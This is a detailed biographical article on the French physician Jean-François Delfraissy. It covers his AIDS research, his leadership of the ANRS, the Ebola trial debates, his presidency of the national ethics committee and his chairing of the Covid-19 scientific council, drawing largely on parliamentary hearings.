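# The career of Jean-François Delfraissy, AIDS physician and president of France's national ethics committee

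## What did Delfraissy do before he led the ethics committee?

Jean-François Delfraissy (born 1948) is a French physician and immunologist who has been president of France's national ethics committee, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), since January 2017. He spent most of his career working on AIDS, first as a hospital doctor and then, from 2005 to 2016, as director of the ANRS, the public agency that funds and coordinates French research on HIV/AIDS and viral hepatitis. From 2020 to 2022 he also chaired the council that advised the government on Covid-19. On 4 December 2026 the Élysée announced that Emmanuel Macron intends to appoint the neurobiologist Hervé Chneiweiss to succeed him at the CCNE (*Proposition de nomination d’Hervé Chneiweiss comme président*, 2026). A committee in each chamber of parliament has yet to vote on the choice.

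President François Mitterrand created the national ethics committee (CCNE) by a decree of 23 February 1983, a year after the birth of Amandine, the first French baby from in vitro fertilisation. René Frydman, the gynaecologist behind that birth, had doubted that such research needed an ethics committee, according to *De l'éthique au droit* (Duée, Didier and Delfraissy, 2024). The committee gives opinions on the ethical problems raised by advances in biology, medicine and health. It began with 33 members and now has 46. Research institutions, ministers, parliament and the high courts propose some of them, the president of the Republic names five from religious and freethinking circles, and since 2021 six seats have gone to associations of patients, disabled people and families. The committee's opinions are not binding, even on parliament. Public authorities can refer questions to it, and it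 can also take up questions on its own initiative (*autosaisine*, or self-referral). By its own count, the CCNE (2023) had produced more than 150 opinions and reports in forty years, two thirds of them in response to the authorities.

### From immunology to AIDS

Delfraissy holds a medical degree and a doctorate in human biology. He began in research, as an immunologist at Inserm, the national institute of health and medical research, and then spent a period in the United States. When he returned in 1983–84 he fell into the world of HIV, as he put it to deputies in December 2016. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires sociales* (2016) has his fullest account of these years. French researchers had published the isolation of the virus in May 1983. Delfraissy was just starting to look after AIDS patients and had no part in the discovery. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's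 *30 ans de sida vus par 3 experts* (2013), he admitted that he had thought the paper important without grasping how much it would matter.

Delfraissy worked at two suburban hospitals in the Paris public system, Antoine-Béclère and Bicêtre. At Bicêtre he headed the emergency department and then internal medicine and clinical immunology, for almost twenty years in all, according to Polytechnique Insights, the review of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. From 1994 to 2004 he also co-directed an Inserm unit there on viruses, neurons and immunity.

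Delfraissy held other posts alongside his hospital work. The CV in *Atelier presse Ebola et Virus émergents* (2015), from a press workshop held by Leem, the French drug industry association, lists him as medical adviser on AIDS at the health ministry from 1990 to 1994 and chairman of the scientific council of the AIDS charity Sidaction from 1999 to 2003. It also lists him as a member of an Inserm scientific commission from 1982, before the date he gives for his return from America, so his membership probably overlapped with his time there.

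### The three advances he claims a part in

When deputies considered his renewal at the CCNE in March 2021, Delfraissy told them that he had contributed to three major medical advances of the previous twenty years. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires sociales* (2021) lists them as a lower risk of HIV transmission from mother to child, combination therapy against HIV, and drugs that eradicate hepatitis C. In his 2013 interview, however, he had dated the first two to the mid-1990s, about twenty-five years before he spoke to the deputies.

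A woman with HIV can pass the virus to her child during pregnancy, at delivery or through breastfeeding. AZT, the first HIV drug, blocks an enzyme that the virus needs to copy itself, and doctors found that giving it to pregnant women protected many of the children. In West Africa, the ANRS trial DITRAME showed in 1999 that even a short course reduced transmission, according to Inserm. François Dabis and colleagues ran that trial. Delfraissy's connection to this research is clearer in his VIAF library record, *Delfraissy, Jean-François, 1948-...., médecin*, which includes a study of how AZT crosses the placenta in the second trimester and another of pregnant women with HIV in three maternity wards around Paris. Some of these French titles may be theses that he supervised.

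HIV makes many errors when it copies itself, so sooner or later a variant appears that resists a single drug such as AZT. Combination therapy uses three drugs at once, and a variant is far less likely to resist all of them. With this treatment, patients who would have died began to live with HIV as a chronic disease. It does not cure them, because dormant copies of the virus's genes remain in long-lived cells, known as the reservoir, and become active again when patients stop taking the drugs. One paper under Delfraissy's name reports that prolonged treatment with valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, did not shrink this reservoir.

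Hepatitis C has no comparable reservoir, so drugs that block its copying machinery for long enough can clear it from the body. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Pr Jean-François Delfraissy : une reconnaissance pour la communauté scientifique française*, Delfraissy said that AIDS research deserves part of the credit for this. At the 2016 hearing, he recalled arguing that the new medicines should be priced and prescribed fairly.

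Delfraissy contributed to these achievements alongside many others, and most of his roughly 500 articles have many authors. One typical study he co-authored covered 674 patients in PRIMO, an ANRS cohort of people in the first phase of HIV infection. A cohort is a group that researchers follow over time, but this analysis was cross-sectional, meaning that it used a single set of observations from patients at the same stage. Although the patients differed greatly, their symptoms correlated strongly with the state of their immune system and the amount of virus they carried. A cross-sectional study can establish such an association, but not what causes what.

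He also worked on a rarer group, the "HIV controllers", whose bodies hold the virus down without treatment. He and the immunologist Jacques Thèze followed such patients at Bicêtre (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Un médecin, une vie*). A paper from this line of research found that the controllers' CD8 cells, white blood cells that kill infected cells, strongly suppressed HIV in the laboratory. If some people can do this unaided, a vaccine might help others do the same. Delfraissy drew the same hope from the case of an 18-year-old Frenchwoman who had been in remission for twelve years, though he called it rare (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Le cas de la patiente VIH en rémission depuis douze ans*, 2015).

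### Running the ANRS

Delfraissy succeeded Michel Kazatchkine as head of the ANRS in July 2005. By 2016 the agency was an autonomous part of Inserm, and Inserm's head proposed the agency's director to the ministers for research and health. The ANRS supported cohort studies and trials, many of which carry an ANRS number wherever they take place. From 2008 Delfraissy also directed Inserm's institute for infectious diseases. According to a Council of Europe biography, he left the agency at the end of 2016 and the institute in 2017.

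Much of the work was abroad. Under him the agency, which had a site in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, built up collaborations with African research sites and dealt directly with the host countries' health ministers. His work in Asia seems to have been mainly in Cambodia. He had gone there earlier in his career to help relaunch an ethics committee and start a first treatment trial after the country's upheavals. Studies under his name cover HIV testing of pregnant women in Phnom Penh and the results of second-line treatment at the city's Calmette hospital.

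Research of this sort is ethically awkward because a rich country's agency pays for the study and often designs it, while the patients may have little access to care and a trial can be their only way to get a drug. Delfraissy told the deputies that the ANRS was the first agency to draw up an ethics charter for research in developing countries. He gave no date, so his predecessors may have contributed as much to the charter as he did.

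In France, Delfraissy involved patient associations in research. He has said that he listened to them, built studies with them and sometimes handed a research question over to them entirely, notably in public health. Most of the evidence for how far this went is his own account, which he gave while asking parliament for a post, although another Council of Europe biography also credits him with close collaborations with the HIV community in France and the global South.

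The largest ambition of those years was to stop the epidemic with treatment. People whose drugs keep the virus under control are much less likely to pass it on, so if health workers found nearly everyone with HIV and treated them right away, new infections should fall. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on AIDS, based its "90-90-90" target for 2020 on this idea. The target was for 90% of people with HIV to be diagnosed, 90% of those diagnosed to be on treatment, and 90% of those on treatment to have the virus under long-term control. Meeting all three goals would mean that about 73% of everyone with HIV had the virus under control.

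The ANRS tested the reasoning in a trial called TasP, for "treatment as prevention". Over five years, in a region hit badly by HIV, Dabis and South African colleagues repeatedly offered people screening at home and offered rapid care to everyone who tested positive. They were looking for an effect on the whole population, which is much harder to show than an effect on the patient being treated. The first results, in July 2016, were inconclusive. They did not establish that the approach reduced the risk of transmission in the short term, and they showed how difficult it was to carry out in the field. This does not refute the biology, since a strategy can fail for practical reasons, but it was a sobering result for the agency in Delfraissy's last year. When the *Quotidien* later asked him whether 90-90-90 could end the epidemic without a vaccine or a cure, he answered that it would take prevention,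 a cure and a vaccine.

### Ebola and the question of randomisation

In October 2014 the prime minister appointed Delfraissy interministerial coordinator for Ebola. He oversaw France's diplomatic, medical and research response, as well as preparations within France. The epidemic had started in Guinea in December 2013, and by September 2015 the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 28,295 cases and 11,295 deaths.

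Delfraissy told the deputies in 2016 that the mission had left him with ethical questions, including whether one can run a randomised trial in an extreme situation. A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to get either the new drug or only the usual care. Chance also spreads other differences between patients across the two groups, so a difference in deaths is good evidence about the drug. For Ebola, the usual care was fluids and support, and more than half of the patients in treatment centres died. Many doctors could not imagine letting chance decide who got the only available drug.

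Delfraissy had already signed *Randomised controlled trials for Ebola* (Adebamowo, Bah-Sow and colleagues, 2014), a letter with 17 signatories that *The Lancet* put online on 10 October 2014. The signatories accepted that randomised trials give robust evidence in most circumstances, but argued that insisting only on them for Ebola was unethical and impractical (summarised in Applied Clinical Trials, *Insisting Only on Randomized Controlled Trials for Ebola Treatments Unethical and Impractical*, 2014). They proposed treating everyone in a study and comparing the death rate with that of earlier patients.

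The opposing case rests on equipoise, or real uncertainty about which treatment is better. If nobody knows whether a drug helps or harms, a patient who does not get it has suffered no known loss, and a randomised trial is the most ethical way to find out. Lanini and colleagues made this argument about Ebola, according to *A systematic literature review of the ethics of conducting research*. The two sides disagree mainly about how much weight to give promising results in animals.

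Médecins Sans Frontières, Inserm and the Guinean authorities set up a trial in Guinea, called JIKI ("hope" in Malinke), to test favipiravir against Ebola. Favipiravir is a Japanese antiviral that blocks the enzyme RNA viruses use to copy their genes. It had a good safety record in humans and had done well against Ebola in preclinical studies, and a WHO panel had agreed in August 2014 that doctors could try such unproven products. *Challenges in preparing and implementing a clinical trial at field level* describes a trial that was open to patients from the age of one and gave everybody the drug, with no comparison group.

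The investigators could not say whether favipiravir worked. Without randomisation, the death rate could change for reasons unrelated to the drug, because patients in one month may be less ill than those in another or get better nursing. They wrote in *Experimental Treatment with Favipiravir for Ebola Virus Disease (the JIKI Trial)* that randomisation would also have strengthened their encouraging findings on tolerance. Nguyen, Guedj and colleagues (2017) later reported in *Favipiravir pharmacokinetics in Ebola-Infected patients of the JIKI trial* that patients' blood contained less of the drug than the team had aimed for, so a weak effect could mean a weak drug or too small a dose.

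The investigators still defended their decision. They had felt unable to randomise, so they could either wait or run a trial without a control group. By running the trial, they learned how to set one up quickly, with the local community, in a way that improved care.

One team did manage to run a randomised trial in West Africa, testing an antibody treatment called ZMapp. *Anti-Ebola therapy for patients with Ebola virus disease* reports that 8 of 36 patients on ZMapp died (22%), against 13 of 35 on standard care (37%). The estimated probability that ZMapp was better was 91.2%, below the 97.5% threshold the researchers had set in advance. With only 72 patients, about a quarter of one percent of all those who caught Ebola in the outbreak, they could not get closer. Neither trial settled its question, but the ZMapp result came with a measure of its uncertainty. The critics of the *Lancet* letter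 therefore seem to have had the stronger argument about evidence, though the trial results do not establish whether doctors in Guinea could have randomised patients in good conscience.

### The patient standing up

Delfraissy traces his interest in ethics to the AIDS wards, before Ebola. He said in 2013 that he had trained at a time when doctors believed in the power of medicine, but the images that stayed with him from around 1985 were of young patients they could do nothing for. As a junior doctor, he had to think about how those patients should die. He also saw hospitals respond badly at first to gay men and drug users who came in as patients, which he told the deputies people had since forgotten.

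Those patients and the associations they formed wanted a say in what researchers studied, which was not how the sick were supposed to behave. Delfraissy describes the change by saying that medicine must take the patient standing up rather than lying down. In 2013 he ranked the associations' place in research among the great advances of the epidemic, alongside the virus's genome and combination therapy. He thought social attitudes had changed much less, and that thirty years on, a person with AIDS still did not get the regard that a person with cancer did. When he presented his career to the deputies in 2016, he said the essential lesson he took from it was that one has to build research around the lives of citizens, and that he had tried to train younger colleagues to do so.

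## How did he come to lead the ethics committee, and what did he change there?

President François Hollande wanted Delfraissy to succeed Jean-Claude Ameisen, an immunologist who had led the CCNE since November 2012. Under Article 13 of the Constitution, the head of state can fill certain posts only after a committee in each chamber of parliament has given its opinion on the candidate. For the CCNE, these are the two social affairs committees, and Delfraissy had his hearing before the deputies on 6 December 2016.

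The candidate answers questions in public, and the members then vote in secret without him in the room. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 20* (2016), the president cannot make the appointment if at least three fifths of the votes cast across both committees are against it, so a candidate can take office even if a smaller majority rejects him. Abstentions and blank ballots do not count as votes cast, so a member who wants to block a candidate has to vote no.

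In 2016, sixteen members of the National Assembly committee voted for Delfraissy to lead the ethics committee and one abstained, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 21* (2016). On 15 December, the government published the decree appointing him, and he took office on 4 January 2017 (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Le Pr Jean-François Delfraissy officiellement nommé président du Comité consultatif national d’éthique*, 2016).

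His first term lasted two years. Emmanuel Macron renewed it in January 2019 and again in 2021, when the Assembly committee voted 16 to 3 in favour, with four abstentions and one blank or void ballot. The Senate committee also approved him that day, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Potentiellement reconduit à la tête du CCNE, le Pr Delfraissy* reported. The next vote, on 10 May 2023, was for a three-year term. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2023) records 27 votes for, 13 against and 3 abstentions. The share of votes cast against him had risen from zero in 2016 to 16% in 2021 and about a third in 2023, still far short of what a veto required. If 30 senators had voted that day, 29 of them would have had to oppose him to block the appointment.

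### What he promised in 2016

Delfraissy told the deputies in 2016 that he had no plan for the CCNE and wanted to watch and listen first. He called himself a cowboy of research who had spent years reacting to emergencies and now wanted time to think. But he found the committee very elitist. Its members were brilliant, he said, but he could not quite find the citizen's place in it, and recent events had shown that citizens and elites could disagree. He proposed reviving regional meetings with the public, which had more or less lapsed in the previous three or four years, and strengthening the press service.

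He also wanted the committee to risk making an occasional recommendation when matters became clear enough. It usually laid out the arguments and left the choice to politicians.

At the time, the CCNE was working mainly on assisted reproduction, the end of life and neuroscience. Delfraissy wanted to add ageing, the cost of new treatments and who gets them, the health of migrants, 3D-printed organs, and big data. The committee later published opinions on several of these, including migrants' health in October 2017, ageing (opinion 128) and access to new treatments (opinion 135).

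Not all of the committee's opinions had much effect. In 2023 he told the Assemblée nationale that opinions 128 and 135 had gone largely unnoticed, although opinion 128 had drawn attention to the situation in care homes well before the scandal over Orpea, a private care-home company. He said opinion 135 was overlooked because it appeared just before the Covid-19 crisis. That cannot be quite right, because in March 2021, a year into the epidemic, he had told deputies that the committee had just published it.

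The committee itself also had not changed much after four years. At the same 2021 hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 65* (2021), he still described it as a rather elitist club of intellectuals, most of them Parisian. He was not opposed to letting one or two non-expert citizens sit in its plenary. Associations got their seats only with the bioethics law later that year. He mostly changed what the CCNE did outside its own meetings, and the largest of these changes was a consultation that the law already required.

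### The états généraux of 2018

France periodically revises its bioethics law, which covers matters such as embryo research, organ donation and assisted reproduction. The 2011 version gave the CCNE the job of organising a public consultation, the états généraux de la bioéthique, before the next revision. Delfraissy learned of this task soon after he arrived, and in January 2018 he told deputies that it was probably the most complex mission anyone had ever given him. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2018) contains his plan for the consultation.

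He wanted to avoid both a debate among experts and a sterile fight between extremes, so he used several channels. Regional ethics forums, run by doctors and carers under the regional hospitals, chose their own topics and held public debates. A website collected written contributions. The CCNE heard associations, learned societies and researchers behind closed doors. Polling organisations picked 22 people of varied backgrounds for a citizens' committee, whose first task was to criticise the process while there was still time to correct it.

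In 2023 the deputy Nicole Dubré-Chirat gave the totals as 271 events with 21,000 participants, 154 hearings and 65,000 online contributions. Delfraissy's figures are higher. In 2019 he spoke of more than 280 regional debates and about 180 hearings, and in 2021 of more than 350 debates and 300 hearings. Dubré-Chirat's numbers are the most exact and probably the safest to use.

By either count, the consultation reached well beyond the committee's usual audience. Delfraissy recalled being convinced that an evening on genomics and gene editing in Brest in January 2018 would flop, but he found the municipal hall full. Interest was very uneven, however. Procreation and the end of life, two of the nine subjects on the CCNE's programme, drew 69% of the online contributions. Delfraissy counted neuroscience among the failures, since hardly anyone outside a few learned societies had debated it.

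### Did opinion 129 ignore the participants?

The dispute that followed was over whether to open assisted reproduction to single women and female couples. The CCNE had opposed this in 2005, arguing that the technique existed to treat medical infertility, but supported it in June 2017, six months into Delfraissy's presidency. The états généraux opened in January 2018, and the committee's summary of them, published that June, was neutral. In September 2018 the committee adopted opinion 129, its own contribution to the new law, which again supported the change.

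Many of those who had attended or written in were opposed. The deputy Jean-Pierre Door complained in 2019 that opinion 129 seemed to contradict what participants had said. Two years later Jean-Carles Grelier, the deputy who followed the CCNE for the Assembly committee, told Delfraissy that the opinion seemed to have struck out the views of the French with a stroke of the pen.

Delfraissy told Door, in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 33* (2019), that the committee's position predated the états généraux and had not changed. He was glad that two members had dissented on this point. He said that the committee did change its position on egg freezing, after the college of gynaecologists and obstetricians convinced it that the procedure was less burdensome than it had thought.

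Treating the consultation as a referendum would have been a mistake, because anyone could attend a debate or post on the site, and a count of opinions mostly measured who had mobilised. Geneviève Levy, a deputy who thought the attacks on the CCNE unjust, said that these people were mostly hostile to change. The citizens' committee, whose members the pollsters had selected for variety, is a better guide to what a mixed group thinks after discussion, but it chose to study genomics and the end of life in more depth instead.

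The critics had a stronger case about the order of events. The CCNE announced its position before it consulted the public and repeated it afterwards. An opponent who spent an evening arguing against the change could reasonably wonder what would have persuaded the committee. Delfraissy's example of a change of mind does little to answer that, because by his own account a professional body did the convincing. Levy suggested that another authority, such as the national commission for public debate, should run the consultation so that the CCNE could concentrate on its opinions. Delfraissy replied that the commission had told him the subject was too specialised for it.

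Opponents also held against him a remark he had made at the start of the états généraux, that ethics does not consist in defining good and evil from above. He told the Assemblée nationale in 2021 that for months afterwards people repeated that the president of the ethics committee did not know what good and evil were. He found this absurd, having looked after people with HIV as a doctor for twenty-five years. He meant that people from different disciplines should start from the scientific facts, listen to one another and build a position together.

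This fits the neutral summary better than it fits opinion 129. The members had disagreed about whether to take sides, and Delfraissy was among those who wanted to give legislators a kind of compass, much as he had promised in 2016. Still, the committee was only advising. Parliament could have refused, but it opened assisted reproduction to these women in 2021.

### Opinion 139 on the end of life

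When Delfraissy had the CCNE return to the subject of the end of life in June 2021, French law already allowed deep and continuous sedation for patients who were close to death and suffering unbearably. This was the main innovation of the 2016 Claeys-Leonetti law, which did not allow assisted suicide, in which patients take a lethal drug themselves, or euthanasia, in which someone else administers it.

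The committee worked for a year and published opinion 139 in September 2022. Delfraissy told the Assemblée nationale in 2023 that the opinion had found that doctors knew the existing law poorly and applied it too little. Even the three intensive care departments at Bicêtre, his old hospital, had different ideas of what deep sedation was. The opinion also called for more palliative care, especially in care homes and at home, though Delfraissy rejected the common view that France was behind, saying there had been no palliative care when he was treating AIDS patients in the 1980s.

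The committee then concluded that good palliative care, even if available everywhere, would not be enough in some cases. If parliament decided to change the law, it was prepared to accept assisted suicide, under ethical conditions, for patients who asked for help to die and whose illness was likely to kill them within weeks or months. It based this position on individual freedom, which it had to weigh against society's duty to protect its most fragile members. According to Delfraissy, it still ruled out euthanasia. It also asked for a national debate before any bill, which led to a citizens' convention and more than 330 regional meetings. Delfraissy attended all nine weekends of the convention. About three quarters of its members wanted to legalise some form of active help in dying, and its report went further than the CCNE by supporting euthanasia as well as assisted suicide.

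In June 2013 the committee had refused to support decriminalising either practice. The deputy Thibault Bazin said the ethical question had not changed since then, and the CCNE seemed to follow whatever political thinking was dominant. Philippe Juvin, from the same conservative party, asked how it could take opposite positions ten years apart, when ethics ought to be a kind of backbone.

Delfraissy answered that some values last, and named dignity, respect for others and the refusal to trade in the human body. But he asked whether a committee should approach today's questions with the outlook of the 1980s. He said that society changes, that young people see these matters differently from his generation, and that the committee has to find a narrow path between scientific advances and social change. In 2019 he had defended the reversal on assisted reproduction in similar terms, adding that the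 committee must explain and justify any change of position.

That is a reasonable defence of changing one's mind, but it doesn't show how to distinguish a better argument from a shift in public opinion. The timing makes this harder, because in September 2018 the CCNE was still advising parliament, in opinion 129, to leave the end-of-life law unchanged and make it better known. Much of the committee's change in position therefore took place within four years, under the same president, and no scientific discovery explains it.

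The idea that the committee was following Macron has less support. Christophe Bentz, the far-right deputy who reported on the 2023 nomination, called the renewal an extension of Macron's political will. But he also said Macron had recently spoken in favour of the Belgian model, which includes euthanasia. If so, the CCNE had stopped short of what Macron wanted.

### How independent is the committee?

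In 2023, Delfraissy himself asked how a body can be independent when the head of state appoints its president and institutions choose some of its members. He gave three reasons for thinking it can.

One was self-referral, which lets the committee choose some of its own subjects, while ministries and other institutions refer others to it. No minister had asked for Opinion 139, for example. Self-referral also gives the president some influence over the agenda. Delfraissy said that he had wanted the members to take up the end of life again, and a president with other interests might have left it alone.

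He also cited the members' character and their mix of professions. Doctors and scientists are traditionally very independent, he said, and they have to reach a common view with philosophers, lawyers and economists. He admitted this was a more subjective argument. Bazin had pointed out in 2021 that the president and ministers name some members, and that the heads of institutions who name others often owe their posts to the government. Delfraissy replied that nobody was more independent than these members and that people build independence over time. The mix of professions seems to matter more than the temperament of doctors, because one person cannot easily impose a conclusion on some forty colleagues who are free to publish a dissent.

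His remaining argument was that the committee only advises. A government has less reason to control a body that cannot bind it. This protects the committee from some kinds of pressure, but does not show that its advice is free from pressure. A government can still quote an opinion that suits it and ignore the rest, and one far-right deputy accused Macron of using the CCNE to get around parliament on ethical questions.

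The appointment itself is still a difficulty, because the Article 13 veto is hard to use and the choice of president therefore rests largely with the Élysée. Until 2023 Delfraissy also had to seek renewal every two years from the head of state whose bills his committee was advising on. He told deputies in 2019 that two years was really too short and that the president should have the same four-year term as the members. The CCNE also depends on the state for money. It had only five permanent staff in 2023, and he had repeatedly asked parliament for more posts. In 2016 he mentioned that the British ethics committee got its funding from the Wellcome Trust, a charitable foundation, and said such an arrangement would seem aberrant in France.

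His best evidence is probably the committee's record of telling governments things they had not asked to hear, for instance about care homes. It is harder to know what a president chosen another way would have said.

### A second consultation and a successor

The CCNE held états généraux again in 2026, with AI among the themes, ahead of the next revision of the bioethics law. Delfraissy had told deputies in 2021 that he would prefer such a meeting between citizens, experts and politicians every five years, but this one came eight years after the last. The CCNE was again responsible for both organising the public debate and giving its own advice, a double role that had caused trouble in 2018.

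In December 2026, more than three years after the vote on Delfraissy's last three-year term, Macron proposed another man, the neurobiologist Hervé Chneiweiss, as president. The Élysée has referred the proposal to the presidents of both chambers, and the committees will vote under the same three-fifths rule. Delfraissy remarked in 2021 that every CCNE president so far had been a doctor, and said he could imagine a woman one day holding the post, and not necessarily a doctor.

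## What did he do as chair of the Covid-19 scientific council, and could he hold both posts?

Delfraissy came to Covid-19 partly through his ethics post. Around 20 February 2020, he attended a WHO meeting in Geneva on the ethics of the epidemic as president of the CCNE, and noticed that the Chinese participants gave no serious answer to any question. He had been only moderately worried in January, but after this meeting and more bad news from northern Italy and the first mathematical models, he alerted the Élysée's health adviser. A group of 23 scientists met on 5 March. He gives this account in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Mission d'information de la conférence des Présidents* (2020) for 18 June, where he admits that he reacted rather late.

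### How the council worked

Within a week of that meeting the government had a scientific council, chaired by Delfraissy. He told the Assemblée nationale in 2021 that he was appointed on 13 March, the day the CCNE published a text on the ethics of the pandemic. That date is two days late, because a health ministry press release of 11 March, *Olivier Véran installe un conseil scientifique pour éclairer la décision publique* (2020), already names him as chair, and the council met at the Élysée on the 12th. He was therefore already chairing the council while his ethics committee was finishing its text, whether or not he had stepped back from the committee by then.

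The other ten members were three infectious-disease specialists, a virologist, an epidemiologist, a modeller, an intensive-care doctor, a GP, an anthropologist and a sociologist. The minister, the Élysée's adviser and Delfraissy had all suggested names on 10 and 11 March, and Delfraissy had never met some of the people chosen. One of those chosen, Didier Raoult, the Marseille doctor who became famous for promoting hydroxychloroquine, missed the first two meetings and was off the list by 16 March. The vice-president of ATD Quart Monde, an anti-poverty charity, joined later to represent civil society. A geriatrician and a child psychiatrist joined only in February 2021, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quatre nouveaux membres au conseil scientifique*.

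At first the council had no legal basis beyond its members' appointments, and Delfraissy called it an unidentified object. The law of 23 March 2020 then required a committee of scientists whenever the government declared a health emergency. The president of the Republic appointed its chair, and the presidents of the two chambers of parliament each named a member. The government had to consult the committee before parliament extended the emergency, and had to publish the committee's opinions without delay.

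The council's members met more than 100 times in the first three months. They met by telephone because they had found that outsiders could get into their video calls. They were unpaid, and an intern from Sciences Po ran the office. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le conseil scientifique Covid-19 presque deux ans déjà* reported that they had produced 69 opinions and notes by early 2022, some requested by the authorities and some on their own initiative. They left drugs and clinical trials to another committee, led by the virologist Françoise Barré-Sinoussi. Delfraissy called the idea of a third, medical power in France a huge joke, and repeated at every hearing that the government decided and the council only advised.

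Outsiders can read the council's opinions but not the discussions behind them. In *Communication comptes-rendus, notes méthodologiques et auditions du CS covid-19*, the deputy Pierre Morel-À-L'Huissier (2021) asked about the minutes and noted that the commission on access to administrative documents had already said there were none. His question lapsed in June 2022 without an answer. Delfraissy also described daily contact with the Élysée and the prime minister's office, by phone and in informal notes, so some of the advice never appeared in an opinion. Comparing published opinions with government decisions therefore captures only part of the council's influence.

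### The first lockdown and the municipal elections

In its opinion of 12 March, the Conseil scientifique COVID-19 (2020) expected an unchecked epidemic to infect at least half the population. If 0.5% to 1% of those infected died, France would have hundreds of thousands of deaths. Closing schools and banning gatherings would slow the virus, but intensive care would probably still be overwhelmed, because so many patients would each need a bed for about three weeks. For the epidemic to die out, people would have to cut their contacts by at least 60%. For example, if each patient infects 2.5 others, a 60% cut brings that number down to one.

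That day the council proposed closing every school, nursery and university, and asked people over 70 to stay at home except for one shopping trip a day. It did not ask for a lockdown, fearing that people who did not yet see the danger would not accept stricter measures, especially if they suspected political motives. Two days later the council found that many were ignoring the advice, and proposed closing bars, restaurants and most shops. On 16 March, after cases had doubled in 72 hours, it called for a strict national lockdown on the Italian model as soon as possible. The lockdown began the next day.

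The government followed all three opinions almost immediately. If the case counts tracked the real epidemic, it grew by a factor of about two and a half in the four days between the first opinion and the third, so waiting for the public to accept an order allowed many more infections. But an earlier order might have met the resistance the council feared. Delfraissy said he had not slept for three or four nights after giving this advice.

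The first round of the municipal elections was scheduled for 15 March. The council called the decision on whether to hold it eminently political, but said it saw no scientific reason to think voting riskier than shopping, provided that voters kept their distance and staff disinfected surfaces. It repeated this on 14 March, in the same opinion in which it called for cafés to close without delay. It added that a sudden cancellation might cause disorder, and that preserving democracy would help to keep the public's trust.

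The first round went ahead. On 16 March the council judged it the wrong time to hold the second, which the government postponed to 28 June. In its *Analyse epidemiologique en prevision du scrutin du 28 juin 2020* (2020), the council pointed out that the authorities had chosen to keep the first round. That is accurate, but the council had given them both a scientific and a political argument for doing so. If the decision was not its business, it should have left out the political argument.

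### Leaving lockdown and reopening the schools

On 23 March the council described lockdown as the only workable strategy, because France could not yet test people on a large scale and isolate those infected. Macron announced on 13 April that France would start to reopen on 11 May. Delfraissy told deputies in June that the council's sixth opinion had proposed early May and that Macron had then set the date. But on 15 April, two days after Macron's announcement, he spoke of that opinion as still to come, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Mission d'information de la conférence des Présidents* (2020). Macron therefore cannot have relied on the written opinion, though the council may well have suggested a date by phone first.

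The council and the government disagreed most clearly over schools. On 20 April the council proposed keeping them closed until September, but the government chose to reopen them gradually from 11 May. The council then advised on how to do it. Its *Avis du conseil scientifique* (2020) of 24 April recommended letting parents keep their children at home, with distance teaching for those who stayed away, as well as staff training and staggered arrival times. The government made the return voluntary at first. In June Delfraissy said that scientists' view of children and the virus had changed since the start of the epidemic, which lends some support to the government's decision not to treat the council's caution as settled.

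He also changed his account of what he had wanted for older people. In April he told deputies that 17 to 18 million people at risk, including those over 65 or 70, would have to stay fairly strictly confined until there was a preventive treatment. In June he complained that people had made him say he wanted everyone over 70 confined, when it was only a recommendation. The council indeed had no power to confine anyone, but his words in April had been much firmer than a recommendation. The government left the matter to individual judgement.

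### From the second wave to vaccination

The council used the spring lull to prepare four scenarios and a prevention plan, and Delfraissy said in June that it did not envisage a second general lockdown. The government imposed a curfew on the Paris region and eight other cities in mid-October. On 26 October the council offered the government a choice between a wider curfew and a lockdown lighter than the first. The government chose the lockdown, which began on 30 October with schools open.

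Delfraissy and Macron disagreed more publicly in January 2021. Delfraissy warned on television that, without further measures, new variants would put France in great difficulty by mid-March, but Macron decided at the end of the month not to lock down. The council's opinions were also slow to be published. The deputy Guillaume Vuilletet complained in *Modalités de publication des avis rendus par le Conseil scientifique* that the media had noticed the delays. He wrote that the latest opinion online dated from 11 March, although the council had adopted another on the 28th. The ministry replied six months later by restating the rule that opinions must be published without delay.

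By 20 March new restrictions covered about a third of the population, and in April the government extended them to the whole country. Delfraissy's forecast was therefore about right. Macron's decision had still given people roughly seven weeks without a lockdown, a benefit that epidemiological forecasts do not measure.

Delfraissy had been cautious about vaccines. In April 2020 he told deputies not to believe anyone who promised one within three months, but he thought a partly protective vaccine might be ready in early 2021. France gave its first doses at the end of December 2020. When the government introduced the health pass in 2021, it had to consult the council on what would count as proof. The government also made vaccination compulsory for health workers. The deputy Yannick Neuder later said that, as a result, an infected nurse with few symptoms could treat a patient on a hospital ward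 but an uninfected, unvaccinated one could not. He raised this with Delfraissy as an ethical question in 2023 and got no direct answer.

### Two posts at once

Compulsory vaccination and the health pass were also questions for the CCNE. Its rules provided for recusal (*déport*), and when Delfraissy took over the scientific council, he handed the committee's presidency to its vice-president, Karine Lefeuvre, and followed its work from outside. In July 2020 he wanted to leave the council and return to the committee, because he thought the council had done part of its job and things should go back to normal. Parliament preferred to keep the council, so he stayed as its chair and also resumed the presidency of the CCNE. From then on he recused himself only from particular subjects. In March 2021, for example, he was taking no part in the committee's opinion on the vaccination campaign.

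In 2023 Delfraissy gave the Assemblée nationale a slightly different account, saying that Lefeuvre had presided over the ethics committee for the six hardest months of the first and second lockdowns. But six months from March 2020 end in September, before the second lockdown, and by his 2021 account he had wanted the committee back in July. Unless he stepped aside again in the autumn, he was probably heading both bodies when the second lockdown began.

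The deputy Jean-Carles Grelier told Delfraissy in 2021 that he had several times seemed to be a judge in his own case. Grelier thought that Delfraissy's holding both posts had made it hard for the CCNE to be heard when it mattered, on which patients got intensive care, on people dying without visitors and on the abandonment of funeral rites. Delfraissy answered that the committee had taken positions on the selection of patients, on care homes as early as April 2020, on vaccination and on leaving lockdown. He thought it right that Lefeuvre and others had presented them. Grelier said he accepted that the committee had worked but doubted that people had heard it.

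Recusal kept Delfraissy out of ethics committee discussions where he would have been judging his own advice. But it also meant that people the public did not know had to speak for the committee, while its president was in the news for chairing the scientific council.

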